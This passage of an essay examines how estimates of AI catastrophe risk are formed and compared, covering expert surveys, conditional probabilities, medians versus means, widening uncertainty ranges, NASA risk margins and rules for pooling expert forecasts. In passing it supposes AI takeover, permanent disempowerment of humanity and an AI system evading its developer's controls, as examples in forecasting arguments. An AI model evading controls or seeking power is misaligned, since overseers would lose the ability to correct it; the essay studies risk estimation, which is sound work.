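| Group: from superforecasters to AI experts, extinction by 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | 0.38% to 3% | 8 |

The choice of event or date can affect an estimate more than the choice between superforecasters and AI experts. The gap between the two groups also depends on the event. For the smaller event of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster gave 70%, higher than the experts' 62%.

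The survey of 272 experts looks alarming mostly because it sets a low bar for "catastrophe". An event that costs $100 billion and kills nobody would count. In a chart Scribner reproduces, these experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% for 2025 to 2030, while LEAP experts gave 1% for 2030 even with rapid progress. But LEAP experts also gave their own smaller event a 62% chance of happening and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, which is much closer to 21.5%.

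Extinction and loss of control are harder to compare. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count as disempowerment but not as a LEAP catastrophe. The reverse might be true of a pandemic made with AI's help that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest in charge. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Someone who accepts that guess and puts the chance of takeover at 40% would put the chance of extinction by that route at 10%, and could truthfully report either number.

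Conditions work in a similar way. If R is rapid progress and C is catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(C | R) P(R) + P(C | not R) (1 − P(R)).

A figure like Williams's 70% is only P(C | R), the probability of catastrophe in a world without regulation or a slowdown. Someone who agrees with the 70%, gives such a world a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 10% otherwise would have an overall estimate of 40%.

*Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement of the panel, partly supplies the missing weights for LEAP. The average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case lies between the 2% and 10% for the other two, the overall figure for 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This is only a rough guide, because it mixes medians with averages and because a commenter on the announcement disputes its reading of how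 experts weighed the scenarios.

Confusing a conditional probability with an unconditional one can change a policy conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI developers who can either race or follow a common rule. Its baseline uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% probability of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. Under that assumption, racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. The paper's cautious alternative uses 25%, a forecasting group's 2022 estimate for AI takeover by 2100, and the difference falls to 21 points. The 25% estimate was not conditional on full-speed development, so the paper reasonably treats it as a low case.

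### What remains when the questions match

If one event always means that a second has also happened, the second can't be less likely than the first. Everyone dying by 2036 would almost certainly mean that more than 10% of people had died within a five-year period, and before 2050. Hubinger's estimate for extinction within a decade therefore commits him to more than about 10% on LEAP's question for 2050. The median LEAP expert gave 5%, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice as high and Turner's is at least nine times as high. Differences in wording can't explain these gaps, which would probably be wider if the questions were identical.

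The people who give the highest estimates also disagree with one another. Williams gives 70% and Jurkovic gives 50% under a similar condition, although Williams's figure should be the lower one because it covers a narrower event with an earlier deadline.

The summit attendees and the 2023 researchers are harder to compare. Both groups considered extinction or permanent disempowerment. The summit question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it covered all causes, which should raise them. LEAP experts attributed about two-thirds of total catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario. If the same share applied to the summit's median of 25%, the figure for AI alone would be about 17%, still more than three times the researchers' 5%. The surveys were also separated by two years of AI progress, and the summit drew people who had already chosen to make careers of the subject.

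The greatest disagreement is between individuals who answered the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the answers of the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. Some of this spread may come from different readings of the question. It set no date, so one researcher may have been thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years.

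The 2022 tournament set a date, but this did little to narrow the range of estimates. For superforecasters and experts together, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Participants had also read the same background material and argued with one another before giving their final answers.

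Differences in the questions asked explain much, and sometimes most, of the difference between headline estimates, but people answering the same question still give very different estimates. A list of best guesses also leaves out how uncertain each person is about their own. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. That is an average over all the panel's questions, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophe.

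Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement is not good evidence that 10% is right, as Kauk acknowledges, because the models learned from much the same text, possibly including the published survey results.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

In the 2022 tournament, the organizers also tested two ways of asking members of the public about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller. Because the organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Specialists who work with small probabilities may also answer more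 consistently than the general public. Still, it's hard to regard either figure as a belief that people held before they were asked.

AI researchers seem less sensitive to wording, at least across the versions of the extinction question that Grace and colleagues tried, where the medians stayed between 5% and 10%. But Grace and colleagues always asked for a probability, so we can't tell from their results how researchers respond when they aren't asked for one.

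A lightly edited version of the same question produced a very different result at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. The organizers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and asked people to choose from ranges instead of writing a number. Either change may have raised the answers, especially if unsure people picked the middle range. But people who attend a public event on AI extinction are hardly typical, and this probably affected the answers more than the parenthesis did.

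Critics of the 2023 survey raise more basic objections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested it may have been biased toward alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that an organization focused on existential risk ran the survey.

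Their own survey, from University College London, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered this question. Existential risk was named in 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

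The 3.4% depends somewhat on how the team sorted the answers, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so the share that mentioned at least one of these worries was between 4.0% and 8.4%, still a small minority.

This 3% is compatible with the 2023 median of 5%, because it is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and mass misinformation a 95% chance could sensibly name misinformation as the bigger worry. Every respondent could have answered this way, and the two surveys would still be consistent. The London survey does undermine the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, which a headline about a 5% chance of human extinction can easily suggest. It predates the warnings of autumn 2026 by two years.

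Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly equals humans in all areas) was inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment in their answers to the open question, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. The disagreement may arise partly because some people who give very low estimates doubt that the dangerous technology will arrive.

### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

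Journalists could accurately have reported the 2023 survey as "researchers say 5%" or "researchers say 16%," because the first figure is the median answer and the second is the mean. A few high answers can produce this gap. Suppose ten people answer 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median, halfway down the list, is 5%. The mean is 16.3%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the two highest answers.

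The answers in the real survey must have had a similar distribution. The lower half of respondents all answered 5% or less, so their average was between 0% and 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the upper half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%. The median researcher was not very worried, but a substantial minority was extremely worried. Reporting only the median of 5% or the mean of 16% hides this split, and perhaps few respondents held a view close to 16%.

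On an ordinary chart, the answers cluster near zero, with a long tail toward 100%. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to each factor of ten, the long tail runs toward tiny probabilities instead. This is because the median estimate of 5% can rise only twentyfold before it reaches 100%, but there is no limit to how many times smaller an estimate can be.

About half of the superforecasters in the tournament gave less than 0.38%, but their answers within that range differed by many factors of ten. An ordinary chart bunches these answers together, so the forecasters appear to agree that the risk is negligible. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in a thousand and near certainty. The skeptics agree with one another only if the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion doesn't matter for the decision at hand.

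An answer of 0% can't be plotted on this scale, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kauk's chart places every answer of 0.1% or less, including 0%, at the bottom of the axis. That is reasonable for a chart, but someone who pools the estimates by averaging log-odds has to decide what small probability a person who wrote "0%" meant. In the group of ten above, replacing the zero with one in a thousand gives a pooled estimate of 4.3%, while replacing it with one in a million gives 2.2%. The ordinary mean is 16.3% either way.

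## The case for widening each estimate's range

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe between 0.01% and 0.1%, and another puts it between 20% and 40%. If both learned all the relevant facts and came to agree, their shared estimate would fall outside at least one of these ranges, so at least one of them is too sure today. An outsider who sees both estimates will notice this, but the disagreement doesn't widen either range, and anyone who relies on only one of the forecasters takes on all of that person's overconfidence.

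This is the best reason to think that the engineering lesson applies to AI even though experts' estimates vary widely. Each p(doom) is a single analysis, much as the Reactor Safety Study was, and other people's analyses don't make it better calibrated. The engineers in the embankment experiment disagreed too, and both groups' limits still missed the true height. Those engineers knew embankments well. People who estimate the effects of machines that nobody has built have less to go on, so their ranges are unlikely to be more reliable.

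A forecaster who accepts this still has to decide how far to widen, and whether the central estimate should move too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A report may conclude that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

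P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument has no serious flaw. The reader still has to judge how likely the argument is to have one, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it did.

Take an analysis that puts AI catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose a reader gives the argument a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and thinks that catastrophe would have a 1% chance in that case. Then

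P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the published figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the analysts refined their calculation and got one in a billion instead, the reader's probability would fall only to about 1 in 100,000.

The same formula lowers a very high estimate. Suppose someone argues that catastrophe is 95% likely, the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe would have a 5% chance if it were. Then

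P(X) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

Rearranging the formula shows why the two cases differ:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Doubt about an argument moves an estimate based on it toward what one would believe without the argument, which may be higher or lower. Ord and colleagues accept that the correction can go either way, and add that it hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

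That example assumes a very small chance of a flaw, which seems too generous for arguments about AI. Consider a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 25%. If each allows a 20% chance that their argument is flawed, and both would fall back on 5% if it were, the skeptic moves to about 1.1% and the worried forecaster to 21%. In odds, the gap shrinks from a factor of 333 to a factor of 24, mostly because the skeptic's estimate rises. The exact result depends on the 5%, which nobody knows how to measure. But with any fallback of a few percent, the correction changes very low estimates proportionally much more than high ones.

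The case for widening applies most strongly to the lowest estimates. The lowest nonzero superforecaster estimate in the 2022 tournament was at most 1 in 100 billion. To defend that number, a forecaster could claim that their argument has about a 1 in 316,000 chance of being wrong, and that extinction would be equally unlikely if it were wrong. Hardly any argument about the rest of the century can be that reliable.

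### How often arguments fail

Retractions give a rough minimum for how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. People also get simple arithmetic wrong, even when lives depend on it. Hospital studies imply that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time.

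An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, more than 100 times too low, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that an argument is sound is

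P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation).

With 95% for the theory, 90% for the model and 99% for the calculation, this comes to about 85%.

Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, an influential analysis put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When the calculated probability is that small, all that matters in practice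 is whether the physics is right.

Two researchers noticed a flaw in the New York analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. When the researchers corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. So an argument for safety can be wrong without the danger being any greater, and the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, P(X | not A), may be very small even when the argument has a substantial chance of being wrong, P(not A).

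Analysts can also reduce P(not A) by adding arguments that don't depend on one another. A later risk analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three. The first was that any black holes it made would evaporate. The second was that, even if they didn't, cosmic rays would naturally make black holes too. The collider's could be dangerous while the natural ones were harmless only if black holes could shed electric charge rapidly, and current physics suggests that they couldn't. The third was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument could hold even if the others failed. Similarly, a skeptic about AI catastrophe with several unrelated reasons for doubt can justify a lower estimate than one with only a single reason.

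### What widening does to the average

Ord and colleagues adjust the estimate itself. Widening the range can also change the central number, depending on the scale, so it may be less cautious than it sounds.

Suppose a forecaster says "1%, but the odds could easily be ten times higher or ten times lower." A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Odds ten times higher are 10 to 99, or about 9.2%, and odds ten times lower are 1 to 990, or about 0.1%. If the two are equally likely, the average probability is about 4.6%. The table applies the same widening to other estimates.

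| Original estimate | Odds divided by ten | Odds multiplied by ten | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 52.6% | 26.9% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 76.9% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 98.9% | 73.1% |

Widening a range in odds moves every estimate toward 50%, and the shift is large even for the moderate estimates that the flawed-argument correction barely changes. A range that is symmetrical in percentage points, such as 10% plus or minus 5, doesn't have this effect. But it can't extend by a factor of ten in both directions, since a 1% estimate can fall by only one percentage point.

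The table's figures also depend on the original number being the middle of the forecaster's range, but it might already have been the average. A forecaster who has thought through how they could be wrong and would bet at 1% should still bet at 1% after writing down a range. If that range extends a factor of ten each way, its middle would have to be about 0.2% to keep the average at 1%. Most surveys collect one number without specifying whether it should be the middle or the average, so a reader who widens every estimate in the same way will adjust some of them for uncertainty they already include.

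### What the range is for

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that logical consistency requires anyone betting on a single event to use the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who is certain that a risk is 10% and someone who thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 19% should therefore accept the same bets on it. If a decision depends only on expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), the range seems useless once the average is known.

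The range still matters when there is something left to learn. Howard uses the example of nuclear plants. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a plant of a certain design fails on average once in 100,000 years, and a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000 years. The average probability of failure is about 1 in 9,200 per year. If one plant fails, the higher failure rate becomes much more likely, and the estimate for the next plant rises to about 1 in 1,100 per year. An engineer who had been certain of 1 in 9,200 would treat the failure as bad luck and keep the same estimate.

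Nobody could learn from an extinction caused by AI, but people can learn from smaller events. Two forecasters who both say 10% may revise their estimates by very different amounts when an AI system evades its developer's controls. One may have expected such incidents whether or not catastrophe follows, while the other may have thought they would happen only in a dangerous world. If forecasters stated ranges in advance, readers could see this difference.

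A range also affects how much research is worth. Suppose a regulator can eliminate a risk at a cost equal to 5% of the loss from catastrophe, so the safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. A regulator who is certain the probability is 10% should buy it and has no reason to pay for a study of the probability. A regulator who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should also buy it if the decision must be made today. But a study that settled the question would have a 50% chance of showing that the probability was only 1%, in which case skipping the safeguard would save a net 4% of the loss. The study is therefore worth up to 2% of the loss, which would justify a great deal of research if the catastrophe could kill billions of people.

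This works only if the range describes something research could reveal. Anyone can split a 10% estimate into 1% and 19%, or into 9% and 11%, without learning anything new.

### NASA's margins

Benjamin and colleagues used the history of rockets, reactors and the Space Shuttle to suggest how much to add to the calculated risk of a new system. Their margin ratio is the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the risk from known ones. The total risk is therefore the calculated risk multiplied by one plus the ratio.

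| Margin ratio | Total risk as a multiple of the calculated risk | Main conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights or other cycles of operation, and a risk that has leveled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz family after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
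| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety; or significant time pressure and new technology, with safety first | Atlas, first 75 flights; the Shuttle as it would have been with its later improvements |
| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, a tendency toward hierarchical management, and cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
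| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, highly hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz family, first 75 flights |

If NASA will accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing a crew and the margin ratio is 4, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. Space agencies routinely keep such reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but traditionally not for the probability of disaster.

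The team used a ratio because fixing a known danger often reduces unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped protect against damage from meteoroids and space debris. An organization that works hard on known risks will probably have fewer surprises.

The table's row for a ratio of 4 could easily describe AI companies racing to train larger models, since "new technology" there includes scaling an existing technology beyond what its designers understand. But multiplying estimates of AI catastrophe by five, as that row would imply, can produce impossible probabilities. It raises the 2% that the median LEAP expert gave for 2100 with slow progress to 10%, but it also raises the summit attendees' median of 25% to 125%.

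Multiplying the odds by five, instead of the probability, avoids a result above 100%. Odds of 1 to 3 become 5 to 3, so 25% becomes 62.5%. But Benjamin and colleagues measured ratios of probabilities, which are close to ratios of odds only when both probabilities are small. The early Soyuz family had a failure probability of roughly 0.7, about ten times the 0.07 from known causes, but the ratio of the odds is about 31. The NASA data therefore don't support multiplying the odds by five for an estimate as high as 25%.

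The team's own conditions rule out the exercise anyway. The factors apply only to a full-scope assessment whose figure for known risks agrees with experience of comparable systems. Those systems must also have long operating records and full assessments. An assessment that knowingly omits important sources of risk doesn't qualify, so NASA's 1995 Shuttle assessment, which covered only part of the vehicle, would fail. The team also describes the table as guidance on typical sizes, "not meant to be prescriptive for all applications."

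Most p(doom) estimates are much further from meeting the conditions. They usually come without a list of scenarios, so nobody can tell what they omit, and no earlier technology provides a record of similar catastrophes. Many people also include a guess for dangers they haven't thought of, and multiplying their number by five would count those dangers twice. Risk reports from AI developers come closer, since they list scenarios. For an individual's p(doom), the NASA work supports the weaker conclusion that a person who reached a low number by adding up the routes to catastrophe they could think of has probably missed some and should raise their estimate.

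### Ranges inside a long argument

Some people estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. Bates, a health economist, studied how uncertainty affects such an estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest. Bates adapted a six-step argument from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith to address catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that artificial general intelligence is invented. The steps include strong incentives to build such systems, safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the AI gaining enough power to permanently disempower roughly all of humanity.

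Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps of the argument gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, drawing one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying them. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates calculated by averaging the log-odds of the results and converting back to a probability.

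So many results are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain. Bates concluded that most people who reason about such arguments overestimate the risk, because they expect high and low errors to cancel.

Readers of the essay soon objected to the averaging. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%, and by Howard's argument that is the number to bet on. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall risk is 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives 9%. Someone who sold insurance at the price implied by 9% would lose money. Averaging log-odds is better supported as a way to pool different people's forecasts, but the 5,000 results were simulated and were not forecasts held by the 42 respondents. Bates replied that both averages discard the most useful result, the shape of the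 distribution, and that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different policies. That is a good reason to publish the distribution, but it doesn't justify treating 1.6% as the risk.

Even the fall from 18.7% to 9.7% depends on whether the widening applies to each step or to the final estimate. Widening pulls each probability toward 50%, and most steps in a long argument have probabilities above 50%, so widening lowers them. Suppose two people both estimate 10%, one directly and the other by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each about 68%. If the first treats odds ten times higher and ten times lower as equally likely, the average probability rises to 27%. If the second does the same for each step and multiplies the averages, the result falls to about 3.3%.

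The second result also requires the errors in the six steps to be independent. Bates's method assumes this, because each simulation mixes answers from different people. If one respondent gives 20% for every step and another gives 90%, their own totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Shuffling their answers together lowers the average to 2.8%. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the ordinary mean for the real survey was about 17%, close to the figure the essay set out to challenge.

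Nate Silver made a similar mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of success at each of six stages. Trump's success at one stage made success at the next more likely, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. Bates lists correlation between the steps, reliance on a survey and reliance on a single model as serious weaknesses of the essay. The model also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticizes a different model, in which several layers of protection guard humanity against disaster. He argues that a person with no view about the layers should reach a higher probability of disaster than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

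Bates's work shows that before giving a range for a multi-step argument, a forecaster has to say which steps are uncertain and whether the same mistake would affect several of them.

### Claims that nobody can test

The blogger titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation whose owners will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, but eventually gives a 1% chance to each factor of ten between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. The middle of this range is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the average is about 1 in 230, which the journalist publishes as the cosmologist's prediction.

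About nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 average comes from probabilities between 10% and 100%, which the cosmologist included only to be modest. The average also depends on the bottom of the range, although it shouldn't. If the cosmologist had been even more modest and extended the range down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, each factor of ten would have received a tenth as much weight, and the average would have been about 1 in 2,300.

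titotal puts the chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at around one in a million this century. Astronomers can rule out high estimates by tracking asteroids and studying old craters, but nobody can do the same for a claim that can't be tested. Widening every range until it reflects our ignorance would therefore direct money and attention toward the most speculative dangers.

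In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid overconfidence, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that their reasoning could forbid almost anything, including dropping a pencil. They answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer works less well for simulations, because people can invent mechanisms that would make running a simulation riskier than not running it.

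For AI, defenders of precaution have a more direct answer to the worry about tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says the worry isn't relevant, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. *x risk agnosticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society should spend something on investigating and reducing the risk unless someone can rule out catastrophe with extreme confidence, perhaps by showing that its probability is below one in a million. This is a sensible argument for research but much weaker support for any particular p(doom), since a wide range can have a substantial average without any evidence for its upper half.

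In the example that turned 1% into 4.6%, almost 99% of the new figure came from the possibility that the right estimate was 9.2%. The forecaster needs a reason to think 9.2% is as likely to be right as the lower estimate. That reason could be known failures of safety training or containment, or an expert's argument that the forecaster can't answer. A forecaster who widens the range only to avoid seeming overconfident is in the same position as the man guessing about Yellowstone.

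## The case for treating expert disagreement as the measure of uncertainty

Forecasters have good reason to widen their range when an informed person's estimate is very different from theirs. If a forecaster who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% meets a careful researcher who has read the same papers and puts it at 25%, the forecaster learns that a competent person can reach 25% from that evidence. Unless the forecaster can find the researcher's mistake, a narrow range around 0.1% is hard to defend. The man who guessed about Yellowstone gave no such reason to widen a range, because he had no evidence for his high figure.

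In the embankment experiment, someone who used the spread between the engineers' predictions instead of their stated limits would have had a range that contained the true height.

Statisticians divide the total uncertainty about a quantity into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's own range + variance between the experts' central estimates.

A single expert's stated range reflects that expert's own uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. Averaged over all the questions in the LEAP panel, the two contributed about equally to the total variance, so a reader who relied on one typical expert would have missed about half of it.

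Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and lies outside both ranges. For two forecasters who put AI catastrophe at 0.01% to 0.1% and at 20% to 40%, the same procedure gives roughly 10% to 20%, which neither of them believes. It is better to keep both ranges and put half the weight on each, so that a decision-maker can see that the risk may be tiny or very large and that neither forecaster supports the values in between.

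The spread of expert estimates can measure uncertainty even if none of the experts is well calibrated. Their mistakes do have to differ, because a mistake they all share does not widen the spread.

### One number from five estimates

Decision-makers often want a single figure, and the pooling rule can change it several times over. Suppose five informed people put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%. The arithmetic mean is 24.2% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together:

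(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/3 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.069.

Odds of 0.069 convert to a probability of 0.069/1.069, or about 6.5%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer. Statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling, and they call ordinary averaging of probabilities linear pooling.

The table shows how the three results change when one person gives a different answer or drops out.

| Change to the five estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
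|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 90% becomes 99% | 26.0% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 24.2% | 5% | 1.7% |
| The person at 90% drops out | 7.8% | 3% | 2.0% |
| The person at 0.1% drops out | 30.3% | 15% | 16.7% |

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that exactly one of the five estimates is right but has no idea which. By Howard's argument, that person should bet at 24.2%. About three-quarters of that figure comes from the 90% estimate, and the mean would be almost the same whether the lowest estimate were one in a thousand or one in a million.

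The median is useful when some extreme answers may be careless or strategic, because raising an answer from 90% to 99% doesn't affect it. But the median also gives the 90% answer no extra weight when there is good evidence that it is right.

Logarithmic pooling makes most sense for people who started from the same probability and then read the evidence differently. If E is some evidence and X is the catastrophe, Bayes' theorem gives

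ln(odds after E) = ln(odds before E) + ln[P(E | X) / P(E | not X)].

The last term measures how strongly the evidence points toward catastrophe. Averaging everyone's log-odds therefore averages the strength of their evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the result as the estimate of a hypothetical expert who received evidence of average strength.

An average gives too little weight to the combined evidence if the experts have seen different evidence. Suppose two people start at 5%, and each learns a separate fact that raises their estimate to 20%. Geometric pooling gives 20%. But if the facts are independent, both when catastrophe is coming and when it is not, someone who knew both should estimate about 54%. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that shared information calls for geometric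 pooling, and private information for a rule that multiplies the evidence together.

### Pooling before or after the news

Supporters of logarithmic pooling often cite a property called external Bayesianity. This means that pooling the experts' estimates and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each estimate first and then pooling them.

Suppose the five people learn of an event that they all consider three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each person's odds triple. The geometric mean of the odds triples too, so the pooled estimate becomes 17.2% whether they pool their estimates before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, pooling before updating gives 49%, while pooling after gives 33%.

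Lohn uses the name for a different property, that the order in which an analyst combines the experts' estimates doesn't matter. Equally weighted logarithmic pooling lacks that property. If an analyst pools A with B and pools the result equally with C, then C has half of the total weight.

Logarithmic pooling also has a defect, because its estimates for separate outcomes may not add up to its estimate for the outcomes combined. Suppose one expert gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment without extinction 20%, and another gives 20% and 1%. Both think the chance of one or the other is 21%, and pooling those totals gives 21%. But pooling the two outcomes separately gives 4.8% for each, or 9.6% in total. The arithmetic mean gives 21% either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula for combining experts can both give estimates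 that add up and be externally Bayesian. Some statisticians think this matters little, because a pooled estimate isn't any one person's belief and need not behave like one.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real forecasts. Those forecasts, unlike estimates of extinction, could be checked against outcomes. The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling changes the result almost fourfold for the five people here, so anyone who publishes a pooled figure should publish the five estimates with it.

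### Giving better experts more weight

All of these rules give the five people equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed what engineers call the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. Brown and Aspinall used it for the British dams. Analysts have also used it for nuclear safety, in work with the European Union and the NRC in the 1990s, and for civil aviation, earthquake resistance and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

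The experts answer questions about the quantities the analyst wants to know, along with test questions from their own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle value, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst then calculates the expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do as badly on the test questions by chance. A separate score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and an expert with very poor accuracy can get no weight.

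*Expert Elicitation*, a review of 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison favors performance weighting because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them.

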